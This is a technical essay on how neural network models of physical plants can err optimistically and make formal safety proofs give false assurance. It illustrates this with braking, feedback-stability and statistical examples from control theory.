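# Optimistic neural plant models and false safety assurance

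## What a proof about a learned plant model says, and what makes the model optimistic

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, a robot arm or the glucose metabolism of a patient with an insulin pump. To prove that a controller will keep the plant out of danger, an engineer needs a mathematical model of how the plant responds to commands, but for many plants nobody can derive an accurate enough model from physics. Engineers often use a learned plant model instead, which is a neural network trained on recordings of the plant to predict its next state from its current state and the command. Software can then prove that the network, when coupled to the controller, never predicts a forbidden state.

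The proof applies to the network, so if the network predicts more grip or a quicker response than the machine has, a controller can pass the proof and still crash the machine. An error is optimistic if it makes the predicted behaviour safer than the plant's real behaviour. Such an error can cause false assurance, in which the proof is correct for the learned model but the property fails on the plant. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in industry, using a car's brake system as the test case. A mismatch between model and plant may conceal unsafe behaviour until integration or acceptance testing, when a defect costs orders of magnitude more to correct, or the tests may miss it altogether.

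### The loop and the proof

The state at step k is xₖ (for a car, say, its speed and its distance from an obstacle), and the command is uₖ. The plant is a function f that gives the next state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). The controller is a function π, often itself a neural network, that gives the command, uₖ = π(xₖ). Plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which each acts on the other's output. The engineer does not know f, but she has a learned model g, fitted by minimising the average squared difference between predicted and recorded next states. She checks the fit on recordings kept out of training, and the average error on them is the held-out error.

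The unsafe set contains the states the system must never enter. The reachable set contains all states the closed loop can enter from given starting states within a given time. The loop is safe if the two sets share no states. Because f is unknown, a verifier computes the reachable set for the loop with g in place of f.

Simulation cannot settle the question even for g, because there are infinitely many starting states and a thousand runs check only a thousand of them. A verifier therefore passes whole sets of states through the loop. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) is a tutorial on the techniques. Suppose the starting states form a box, with speed between 19 and 20 m/s and distance between 30 and 31 m. The verifier first passes the box through the controller to get a range that contains every command the controller could issue there. The crudest way is interval arithmetic.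 Take a neuron that computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 1), with a and b each between 0 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3, and this interval goes on to the next layer. Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds are loose because it ignores that the same a feeds several neurons. A tighter method, CROWN, bounds the whole network between two linear functions of its input, but it takes more computation.

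The verifier then passes the box of states and the range of commands through g in the same way. This produces a box that contains every state the model can reach in one step. The verifier uses that box as the input for the next step and repeats the process up to the time limit. If none of the boxes touches the unsafe set, the proof is finished.

Each output becomes the next input, so slack in the boxes compounds over time, a problem Everett treats as central to the subject. After enough steps, the boxes may overlap the unsafe set even when no trajectory of the model enters it. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into small cells. For example, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) bounds the controller's actions in each cell and determines which cells the loop can reach next.

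Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, prove safety without stepping through time. They join the learned model and a neural controller into a single network, bound that network between linear functions in each region of the state space, and search for a barrier function. A barrier function is a non-negative function of the state. It is at most a small number η on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and its expected value grows by at most β per step while the state is safe. If one exists, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0005, for example, the probability is at least 97% over 40 steps. This probability applies to the network plus zero-mean random noise. The noise changes from step to step and largely averages out over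 a manoeuvre, so it does not represent the effect of a road with too little grip, which persists at every step.

All these methods round outwards, so the enclosure always contains the reachable set of the loop with g. The resulting theorem is that from every listed starting state, for the stated time, the loop made of g and π stays out of the unsafe set. The plant f does not appear in the theorem, and neither rechecking the proof, which is correct, nor using more computing power would change that. A better verifier can even make things worse, because the loose boxes of a crude one leave an accidental margin that may cover the gap between g and f, and tighter bounds remove that margin.

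### A car braking in front of an obstacle

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its controller commands full braking 30 m from an obstacle. In the learned model, the brakes take effect after 0.1 s and then slow the car at 8 m/s². The modelled car covers 2 m during the delay and another v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 m while braking, where v is the initial speed and a is the deceleration. It stops after 27 m, so the verifier certifies the manoeuvre with a margin of 3 m.

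On a slippery part of the road, the plant has a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², so the car needs 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m to stop. It reaches the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s, more than half its original speed.

Now suppose the patch makes up 1% of the held-out samples and the model is exact on the other 99%. The deceleration error is 2 m/s² on the patch and zero elsewhere, so the root mean square error is √(0.01 × 2²) = 0.2 m/s², or 2.5% of the predicted value. Most engineers would be pleased with that. A careful engineer might still include this error in the proof as an uncertainty and have the verifier use the worse value, 7.8 m/s². She might do the same for the delay, whose root mean square error is 0.02 s.

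| What the calculation assumes | Delay | Deceleration | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.10 s | 8.0 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| Model, less the held-out deceleration error | 0.10 s | 7.8 m/s² | 27.6 m |
| Model, with both held-out errors | 0.12 s | 7.8 m/s² | 28.0 m |
| Model, with twice both errors | 0.14 s | 7.6 m/s² | 29.1 m |
| Plant on the slippery patch | 0.30 s | 6.0 m/s² | 39.3 m |

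The proof holds under all three allowances. Tripling both errors gives 30.2 m, which would just defeat the proof, but only because of where the obstacle happens to be. If the obstacle were at 31 m, the proof would hold with the tripled errors too, even though the car would still need 39.3 m.

Verifiers take their error figures from held-out data. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) builds confidence bounds from a network's errors on validation samples, with one interval for each dimension of the state, and lets an imagined adversary choose the worst error inside them. For the braking car, the result depends on the width of that interval. An interval that covers 95% of the errors has zero width, because 99% of the errors are zero. An interval that covers the largest error exposes the danger, but only if the slippery patch was recorded,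 and it makes the verifier treat every dry road as slippery.

Gupta and Hwang also run the calculation backwards from the unsafe set to find the starting states from which a controller is safe. For this car at 30 m, with no allowance for error, the backward calculation classifies every speed up to 21.1 m/s as safe. The true limit on the patch is 17.3 m/s, so the assurance is false there for speeds between 17.3 and 21.1 m/s.

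### Why the direction of an error matters more than its size

The model error at a given state and command is the difference f − g. Held-out error measures its size. Safety depends on the component that points towards the unsafe set, and "towards" needs some care. One step of weaker braking hardly changes the car's distance from the obstacle. It leaves the car going faster than predicted, and the lost distance shows up later. So the right yardstick is the margin that remains at the end of the manoeuvre. Leaving the delay aside, a car at distance p and speed v ends up, according to the model, with a margin

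V(p, v) = p − v²/16.

An extra 0.1 m/s of speed reduces this margin by 0.25 m at 20 m/s and by about 0.06 m at 5 m/s, so the same error is four times as harmful at the higher speed. No error in the predicted cabin temperature affects the margin.

V stays constant along the model's own trajectory. Along the plant's trajectory, it changes at the rate ∇V · (f − g), where f and g now stand for rates of change and ∇V is the gradient, the list of sensitivities just computed. On the patch, the speed falls 2 m/s² more slowly than predicted, so V shrinks by (v/8) × 2 = v/4 metres per second. Over the 33.3 m of braking, this adds up to 8.3 m, the difference between 33.3 m and 25 m. The longer delay accounts for the other 4 m. Optimistic error is the part of f − g that lowers V. An assurance is false when enough of this error accumulates to use up the margin.

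The same product appears in the equation that Gupta and Hwang solve. Their adversary enters only through ∇V · d, where d is the model error, and it does the most harm by pushing each component of d to its limit in the direction set by the sign of the gradient. Errors perpendicular to the gradient do not affect the product. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies part of this idea to training by giving extra weight in the loss function to the state dimensions that matter most for safety. The paper describes this weighting as heuristic and reports better verified safety with it than without it. But a squared loss, weighted or not, penalises errors of +2 and −2 equally.

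A model with larger errors can be safer to use in a proof. Suppose a second model of the car predicts a 0.3 s delay and 6 m/s² everywhere. It is right on the patch and wrong on the other 99% of the samples, so its deceleration error is about 2 m/s² root mean square, ten times that of the first model. An engineer who ranks models by held-out error will reject it, but a proof based on it would not have certified braking at 30 m. Its errors are pessimistic. They reduce performance, because the car must slow down earlier than a dry road requires, but they cannot produce a false proof that the car stops in time.

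Whether a model is pessimistic depends on the unsafe set, though. If a lorry is following close behind, a model that underpredicts how hard the car brakes is optimistic about a rear-end collision.

In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) state, based on an earlier theorem, that safety properties transfer from model to plant if and only if the model's reachable set contains the plant's at every time step and in every test case. They call this reachset conformance, where conformance means agreement between a model and the plant's recorded behaviour or a known physical law. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks it as the weakest of three conformance relations. The other two are simulation conformance and trace conformance, which requires the model to be able to reproduce every whole sequence of the plant's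 outputs. A model that predicts a single next state can hardly achieve reachset conformance, so the methods that aim for it make the model predict a set. Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that with finitely many measurements, one can check the containment on the samples but cannot prove it in general.

A model can support a safety guarantee for one particular unsafe set even if its predicted set of next states does not always include the true one. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, first require this inclusion, then point out that safety still holds without it as long as the worst predicted outcome is at least as bad for safety as the true outcome.

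Their experiments also show how much a pessimistic assumption can reduce what the method recovers. The method needs an upper limit on how sharply the plant's response can change between neighbouring states. On a textbook system in which the command changes speed and speed changes position, the true limit is 1.73. The method recovered the entire zone in which safe operation is possible with an assumed limit of 1.90, but only about 1% of it with 2.00. This is a small, discretised toy problem, and the drop will not be so abrupt everywhere, but it explains why engineers do not simply assume the worst.

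### Where the optimism comes from

One source of optimism is smoothing. A network trained on squared error predicts an average wherever its inputs do not distinguish two cases. If nothing in the recorded state distinguishes the slippery patch from the dry road, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.98 m/s² everywhere. The result is nearly the optimistic model of the example, even though training worked as intended. Smoothing also occurs when the inputs do distinguish the cases but the plant's response jumps between them. The network tends to replace the jump with a ramp, which is too favourable on one side of the jump.

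Such jumps are worst in physical contact. When a gripper meets a table, the force rises from zero to a large value within a tiny distance. Engineers call the steepness of this rise stiffness, and stiffer contact brings the dynamics closer to a true discontinuity. A model that smooths out the rise predicts a gentler impact than the real one.

Actuators also saturate, which means that beyond a certain command, a motor or brake produces no more force, speed or rate. Recordings of ordinary operation mostly contain moderate commands, for which doubling the command roughly doubles the force. A network that extrapolates this pattern to large commands will predict stronger emergency braking than the hardware can deliver.

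A model can also be optimistic because the recordings lack a regime, meaning a range of conditions in which the plant follows one pattern of behaviour, such as gripping or sliding. If nobody drove the test car on ice, the network extends its dry-road pattern to ice. The held-out error can still be zero, because the held-out samples come from the same drives.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a simulated case close to the braking example. They used a world model, a large learned model that predicts, often as video, what follows from a robot's actions. They trained it on 1,500 runs of a simple simulated car, none of which included a slippery zone, and then added a zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Existing safety filters, which override the driver when a learned safety score drops too low, let the car hit an obstacle. One of these filters checks for disagreement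 among several copies of the prediction network, but the copies disagreed no more inside the zone than outside. They had all learned from the same runs without a slippery zone, so they made similar errors.

The case shows that a network can be optimistic without any visible sign of uncertainty. It is limited as evidence, though, because Cao and Bansal placed the zone there on purpose, and a learned safety score is not a proof.

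Delay is the easiest source of optimism to overlook. It accounts for 4 m of the braking model's 12.3 m error, and a model trained to predict the next state from the current one usually can't account for it unless the engineer adds past commands to the input. Observations can also arrive late. In hardware trials, Cao and Bansal had a robot arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and fed the world model camera images and joint readings that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second. The best existing filter rescued half as many of the failing throws as their own method, which compares each prediction with the next observation. They suspect the existing filters did worse because stale observations still look like ordinary training data.

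There are probably two reasons why a learned model's errors are more often optimistic than pessimistic. First, people record plants while operating them carefully, so the regimes missing from the data tend to be the dangerous ones. Second, if an engineer tunes the controller π on the model g, as Gupta and Hwang do before they verify it, the tuning favours actions for which g predicts a good outcome, and some of those predictions are good only because g is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same effect in planners, which repeatedly return to the predictions they score highest. Errors that are evenly balanced over the recorded data can therefore become mostly optimistic over the states the controller visits.

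## Control theory: how a small model error can hide an unstable loop

In the braking example, the controller gives one command, and the car loses 12.3 m because of the model's errors. Most controllers instead correct their commands many times a second, based on how the plant responded to earlier ones. This feedback usually reduces the effect of a model error, which is why engineers can control machines they have modelled only roughly. But feedback can also amplify the error until the loop oscillates or diverges, and engineers cannot tell which will happen from the average error on recorded data. Control theorists worked out most of this using hand-built models and plants described by a few equations, but their results also apply to learned models because they do not depend on how the engineer obtained the model.

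### How fast the model and the plant can drift apart

Suppose the plant follows x′ = f(x) and the model follows z′ = g(z), where the prime means rate of change and both functions already include the controller. Both start from the same state. Suppose also that f and g never differ by more than ε, and that f changes by at most L, called the Lipschitz constant, for each unit of distance between two states.

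Let D be the distance between the two trajectories. The model error adds at most ε to its growth rate. Once the trajectories are apart, the plant would also move at different rates from the two states, which adds at most LD. Hence D′ ≤ LD + ε, and because D starts at zero,

D(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^{Lt} − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 2 per second, the bound is 0.03 after 1 s, 0.27 after 2 s and 2.0 after 3 s.

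A long prediction therefore needs a very accurate model. In *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) derive a similar condition for a controller that plans N steps ahead with a learned model. The one-step error it can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/Lᴺ, where L is now the growth factor per step. With L = 1.2, planning 20 steps ahead instead of 5 divides the tolerable error by 15, so the method aims for a horizon of a single step. Mittal and colleagues suggest either inferring the actual error conservatively from the Lipschitz constants or estimating it from a test set. As in the braking example, a test set without a slippery patch underestimates the error.

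The growth bound is a worst case, reached only when the plant pushes neighbouring states apart everywhere and the error always points the same way, as when the plant is x′ = 2x + 0.01 and the model is z′ = 2z. Stabilising feedback stops the plant from pushing states apart. If the command adds −5 times the state to both, the plant becomes x′ = −3x + 0.01 and the model z′ = −3z, and the distance between them never exceeds 0.01/3 = 0.0033. But a Lipschitz constant doesn't distinguish growth from decay, so L is now 3 and the bound allows a distance of 27 after 3 s. A sharper version replaces L with the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, here −3, and gives the correct limit of 0.0033.

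So feedback can make a model error almost harmless if ε stays as small as it was in the recordings. But ε is the largest error over the states and commands that occur, and the controller determines the commands.

### A lag that the step response barely shows

Engineers write a linear plant as a fraction in s, where s stands for taking the rate of change. The model 100/(s + 1) means y′ + y = 100u. A constant command of 1 takes the output y to 100, and y covers 63% of the way in the first second. Suppose that the real plant is

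100 / ((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

This is the same plant with two extra lags of 25 ms each, such as the response times of a motor drive and a sensor.

When the command steps from 0 to 1, the outputs of the model and the plant look almost the same. The largest difference, 4.5 on a scale of 100, occurs after 0.12 s. After one second the model is at 63.2 and the plant at 61.3, and the root mean square difference over six seconds is 1.4. *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for the JuliaControl software, uses this pair of plants. With noise of standard deviation 2 added to the simulated measurements, it is very difficult to tell which of the two fits better, according to the tutorial. This is true by eye, but a statistician who compared the squared errors of both candidates on the tutorial's 61 samples would choose correctly more than 99% of the time. To do this, she would first have to suspect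 the lags and build the second candidate.

Now close the loop with unit feedback, u = r − y, where r is the desired output. The model's loop is y′ = −101y + 100r. It is stable, and it would be stable with any positive gain in place of 100. For the plant with gain k, stability depends on the roots of

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + k = 0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + (1 + k).

The Routh test shows whether all roots lie on the stable side without computing them. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the product of the two middle coefficients must exceed the product of the outer two. Here the middle two multiply to 0.0532, so 1 + k must be less than 0.0532/0.000625, or about 85, which puts the limit gain at about 84. At k = 100 the outer two multiply to 0.0631, which exceeds 0.0532, so the loop is unstable.

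When the desired output steps to 1, the model's output rises to 0.99 and stays there. The plant's output oscillates seven times a second, with swings that double about every half second, and it passes 2 within a quarter of a second. If the unsafe set starts at y = 2, the plant has entered it by then, even though the verifier's safety proof is correct for the model.

The two lags matter much more in the loop because commands change faster there. The model's error is 0.5% of its predicted output for a command that varies at 0.1 radians per second, 5% at 1 rad/s, and 114% at 44 rad/s, where the plant's loop oscillates. Gentle operation produces slow commands, so the recordings show the small errors. But the model's loop reacts within about 10 ms, a fifth of the combined lag, and a controller that fast generates the rapid commands for which the model is wrong.

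JuliaControl took the example from the textbook *Feedback Systems* by Åström and Murray, who use the same numbers and also find one closed loop stable and the other unstable. Anyone who knows about the lags can easily fix the problem by lowering the feedback gain. JuliaControl lowers it to 0.2, which cuts the total gain around the loop from 100 to 20. The plant's loop is then stable, and its gain could rise more than fourfold before the loop became unstable again.

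### The delay margin

Engineers can calculate how much missing delay a loop tolerates. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the further phase lag that the loop can take at this frequency before the returning signal reinforces itself. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians at frequency ω, so the loop tolerates a delay of

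delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency,

with the phase margin in radians. For the model 100/(s + 1) and lower gains, this gives:

| Loop gain | Phase margin | Crossover frequency | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.6° (1.58 rad) | 100 rad/s | 16 ms |
| 20 | 92.9° (1.62 rad) | 20 rad/s | 81 ms |
| 10 | 95.7° (1.67 rad) | 10 rad/s | 168 ms |

The phase margins are all large and almost equal, but the delay margins differ by a factor of ten. An engineer who looks only at the phase margin will not notice how fragile the fastest loop is. If the recording equipment pairs each measurement with a command issued 20 ms after the correct one, the learned model will omit 20 ms of the real delay. This extra delay is enough to destabilise the loop with gain 100, while the other two loops remain stable.

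A lag is milder than a delay of the same length because it also weakens fast signals. A pure delay of 50 ms would limit the gain to 32, whereas the two lags of 25 ms allow a gain of up to 84. Treating every missing lag as a delay is therefore cautious, and an engineer using the table needs only an upper limit on the total.

### An actuator limit outside the data

With the lags, the held-out error is small but not zero. An actuator limit can hide an unstable loop even when the error is exactly zero. Consider

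x′ = x + sat(u), with u = −2x,

where sat(u) equals u as long as |u| is at most 1 and stays at 1 or −1 beyond that. Left alone, the plant moves away from zero. The controller pushes it back, and while |x| is below 0.5 the command stays within the limit and x′ = −x.

Suppose all recordings have |x| below 0.5, as they probably will because the controller keeps the plant there. The linear model x′ = x + u, learned from these recordings, is exact on every held-out sample, so an interval built from held-out errors adds no margin. With u = −2x, the model's loop is x′ = −x. The squared distance from zero, x², shrinks from every nonzero start, which proves that the model's loop is stable everywhere.

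On the plant, the command reaches its limit at x = 0.5. For x ≥ 0.5, x′ = x − 1, which is negative below x = 1 and positive above it, so the plant returns from a start at 0.9 but diverges from a start at 1.1. The model predicts that x falls from 1.1 to 0.05 in three seconds, but on the plant it rises to 3.0. A better controller would not help, because beyond x = 1 even the full command cannot bring x back down. The model correctly predicts that x returns from 0.9, but it underestimates the time to reach 0.5, predicting 0.6 s when the plant takes 1.6 s.

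In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture on dangerous control systems, Stein (2003) lists as a basic fact of the field that loops with unstable components are only locally stable. His examples include the Gripen fighter prototype that crashed on landing in 1989. This fact gives engineers an easy way to check a learned model. Every real actuator has a limit, so if a plant diverges without control and a verifier proves that the closed loop is stable from every starting state, the model must be missing that limit.

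### Plants that leave little room for error

Stein also explains why small model errors are more dangerous for some plants than for others, whatever the controller. His argument uses the sensitivity S, whose magnitude |S| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency, so feedback helps only where |S| is below 1. A large |S| also means the loop is fragile, because a change of 1/|S| in its response at that frequency, in the worst direction, is enough to bring it to the edge of instability.

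Hendrik Bode found that the logarithm of |S|, summed over all frequencies, is fixed. If the plant and controller are each stable, the sum is zero, so every improvement at one frequency is matched by an equal deterioration elsewhere. If the plant has an unstable mode that grows as e^{pt}, the sum is πp, and deterioration outweighs improvement. Stein argues that on any real machine these tradeoffs must be made below some frequency Ω, which he calls the available bandwidth, because unmodelled dynamics make the plant's response unpredictable above it. A designer therefore can't spread the deterioration thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, as the theory would otherwise allow. At best, |S| is constant at e^{πp/Ω} below Ω.

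Stein illustrates this with a person balancing a stick on a hand. A stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top falls at the rate p = √(9.81/ℓ), and Stein puts the human bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. With a bandwidth of 12 rad/s, the smallest possible peak of S is 2.3 for a 1 m stick, 4.5 for 30 cm and 13 for 10 cm. The loop with the 10 cm stick can therefore fail after a change of 0.075 in its response at some frequency, whereas one with the 1 m stick can survive a change of up to 0.44. A learned model that is accurate enough for the 1 m stick may be useless for the 10 cm one, and tuning the controller cannot change that.

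### Optimal controllers without margins

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) automatically leaves room for some model error. It takes a linear model and chooses the feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. If there is a single command and sensors measure the whole state, the loop remains stable as long as the plant responds more than half as strongly as the model predicts, with no upper limit. The loop's phase margin is also at least 60°.

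Sensors usually measure only part of the state. A Kalman filter estimates the rest by running the model alongside the plant and correcting it with each measurement. Engineers call the combination of regulator and filter LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. Each half is optimal for the model, but in 1978 John Doyle showed with a two-equation counterexample that the combination has no guaranteed margin.

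In his plant,

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w and x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w.

The sensor measures only x₁, with noise, and w is a random disturbance. The number m is the strength with which the plant responds to the command, and the model assumes m = 1. The designer chooses a weight q on deviations and an assumed disturbance intensity σ. The optimal gains are then f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the regulator and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter. Stability requires, among other conditions, that

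1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

The first inequality fails once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), and the second fails if m is too small. With q = σ = 1, the upper limit is 1.056, and a full Routh test puts the lower limit at 0.92. The loop is therefore unstable if the plant responds 6% more strongly than the model, or 8% more weakly. With q = σ = 100, a response 0.7% stronger is enough to make it unstable. Tuning q and σ helps little, since df is never below 16 and the upper limit therefore never exceeds 1.0625. If sensors measured both states, the regulator with q = 1 would tolerate any m above 0.47.

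An engineer modelling the braking car can err on the safe side by assuming weak brakes. But errors in either direction destabilise Doyle's loop, so no single value of m gives a pessimistic model that a safety case could rely on.

The example is extreme in that the disturbance enters both states at once. An engineer who instead designs the filter for a very large disturbance that enters only through the same input as the command recovers nearly all of the regulator's margin. But even the regulator's guarantees do not cover delay. In Doyle's plant with both states measured, raising q from 1 to a million improves the phase margin from 62° to 90° but cuts the delay margin from 270 ms to 1.6 ms. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design. The same advice holds for learned linear models. In *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, Abuduweili and Liu (2026)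 found that all 40 controllers of a standard type were stable on the learned model and unstable on the simulated plant.

### Controllers that adapt to the wrong model

An adaptive controller learns from the plant during operation, changing its own gains until the plant behaves like a chosen reference model. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several such algorithms stable from any initial state, but the proofs still assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between the command and the output.

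In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They took an algorithm designed for a first-order plant, 2/(s + 1), and ran it on a plant that also had a fast, well-damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). As in the lag example, the simple model's loop is stable at any feedback gain. The full plant's loop, by the Routh test, becomes unstable at a gain of about 17, where it oscillates at 16.1 rad/s. The simulations started at a safe gain of 0.65.

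When the reference signal contained a sinusoid at 16.1 rad/s, the output and the gains grew until the system became unstable. The system remained stable with a slightly larger sinusoid at 8 rad/s. Disturbances at the output were worse, since even a small sinusoidal one at 8 rad/s, with a constant reference, made the feedback gain drift until the loop failed, although the output had seemed to settle. A constant disturbance had the same effect if it was large enough or lasted long enough.

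The gain drifts because the algorithm computes it by multiplying the tracking error by other signals in the loop and integrating the product. If both contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, their product can have a non-zero average, which makes the integral grow without limit. A constant reference also determines only one number, while the algorithm adjusts two gains, so many pairs of gains fit equally well. A disturbance can push the algorithm along these pairs, and the tracking error does not show that the gain is approaching 17.

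According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time before a test reveals a problem. They proved that parts of the adaptation mechanism can amplify signals without limit, but their argument that this leads to instability is partly heuristic and relies on the simulations. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice. In this example, the drift can be prevented by using a reference signal with enough variation at low frequencies, or by switching off adaptation when the data carry little information. General guarantees took much longer to develop. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes practical stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem,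 and offers a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

### Measuring closeness for feedback

Similar open-loop step responses do not guarantee similar closed-loop behavior, and systems with very different step responses can behave almost identically under feedback. Suppose the model is 100/(s + 1) and the plant is 100/(s − 1). After a unit step in the command, the model's output settles at 100, while the plant's grows exponentially and reaches 639 after two seconds. The model would fail a held-out test of this response. Under unity feedback, however, the closed loops are 100/(s + 101) for the model and 100/(s + 99) for the plant. Both settle within a few hundredths of a second, the model at 0.99 and the plant at 1.01.

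Engineers therefore need a distance between plants that reflects how they behave under feedback. The earliest is the gap metric. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) defines it as a measure of how misaligned the graphs of two plants are, where a plant's graph is the set of all its finite-energy input-output pairs. An unstable plant also has a graph, so the metric can compare it with a stable plant. Its graph contains only the inputs that keep the output energy finite, each paired with its output.

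A later version, the ν-gap or Vinnicombe metric, is easier to compute. For plants with one input and one output, it is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the two plants' responses at that frequency. A side condition counts unstable roots, and if it fails, the gap is 1. Where both responses are very large, the denominator makes the distance small, because strong feedback overrides such differences. For 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1), the largest value occurs at zero frequency, where the responses are 100 and −100, and it is 200/10,001 = 0.02. With 0.5 in place of 100, the side condition fails and the gap is 1, as it should be, since unit feedback is then too weak to stabilise the second plant.

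For the lag example, JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.888. Åström and Murray give 0.98, but the formula's maximum, near 66 rad/s, is 0.888. Glenn Vinnicombe, who introduced the metric, recommended an upper limit of 1/3, and both values are far above it.

A gap becomes a guarantee only in combination with a particular controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) sets out the standard theorem. Let b₁ be the stability margin of the controller with the model, a number between 0 and 1, and let δ be the ν-gap between model and plant. If δ < b₁, the controller also stabilises the plant, and its margin b₂ there satisfies

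arcsin b₂ ≥ arcsin b₁ − arcsin δ.

The paper adds that its own gap values measure only how far apart its models are, and certify nothing without the controller's margin. With unit feedback, the margin for the model is 0.707 at the gains used here:

| Plant, compared with its first-order model | ν-gap | Margin with the model | Theorem guarantees stability? | Actual loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 25 ms lags, gain 100 | 0.89 | 0.71 | no | unstable |
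| Two 25 ms lags, gain 20 | 0.52 | 0.71 | yes | stable |
| 100/(s − 1) | 0.02 | 0.71 | yes | stable |

The test is sufficient but not necessary for stability, and its outcome depends on scaling. The second row treats the reduction in gain from 100 to 20 as part of the plant. If the engineer treats it as part of the controller, the gap is 0.89 and the margin only 0.21, so the theorem does not guarantee stability, even though the loop is the same. Abuduweili and Liu derive a comparable test for learned linear models. Stability near the target carries over from the model to the real plant if the error in the model's closed-loop derivatives there is smaller than the distance from the model's loop to the nearest unstable one. Failing their test does not prove instability either.

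All of these tests require knowing how far the model is from the real plant, whose exact equations are unknown. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) estimates the ν-gap between two plants directly from input and output experiments, without first fitting a model. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) instead restricts what the network can learn. It uses data recorded with a known stabilising controller and admits only models that are stable with that controller, even if they are unstable alone. This excludes models that contradict the recorded stability, but it does not guarantee that a new controller will stabilise the plant. If an engineer records the lagged plant at gain 20, the first-order model is admitted because both loops are stable. If she then relies on the model and raises the gain to 100, the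 model's loop remains stable but the plant's loop becomes unstable.

The ν-gap also applies only to linear plants whose behaviour does not change over time. An engineer would have to linearise a neural network around an operating point, and the guarantee would hold only near that point. Around x = 0, the gap between the plant with the actuator limit and its linear model is zero, yet the plant's state diverges from every starting point beyond 1.

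## Statistics: why held-out accuracy misses the errors that matter

No number of recordings of ordinary operation would expose the mistake in the linear model of the plant with the actuator limit. Held-out error depends on how people collected the recordings, but a safety proof needs a bound on the model's error at the states and commands that the new controller will produce. Several statistical effects make these two errors differ. Some hide optimistic and pessimistic errors alike, and others make the hidden errors optimistic.

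### Regimes too rare for the test

Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the plant enters a regime that the model gets wrong. A test set of 1,000 independent runs has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of missing this regime entirely. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day would enter it about ten times a day.

A test in which the regime never occurred still puts an upper limit on how likely the regime is. If its probability per run is p, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^{−np} and falls to 5% when np = 3. Any p above 3/n would therefore produce such a test less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the upper 95% confidence limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, provided that n is above 30. For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3%. Showing that the probability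 is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without the regime occurring, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. This is the most favourable case, because any death would increase the distance required. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

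The n in the rule counts independent runs, not samples. A thousand runs of 500 samples each contain half a million samples, but if the road surface stays the same throughout a run, there are only 1,000 chances to meet a slippery one. The limit is therefore still 0.3%, not the 0.0006% that the formula would give for n = 500,000. Randomly assigning single samples, instead of whole runs, to training and test data also puts samples recorded 10 ms apart on both sides of the split, so the test mostly measures how well the network fills in runs it has already seen.

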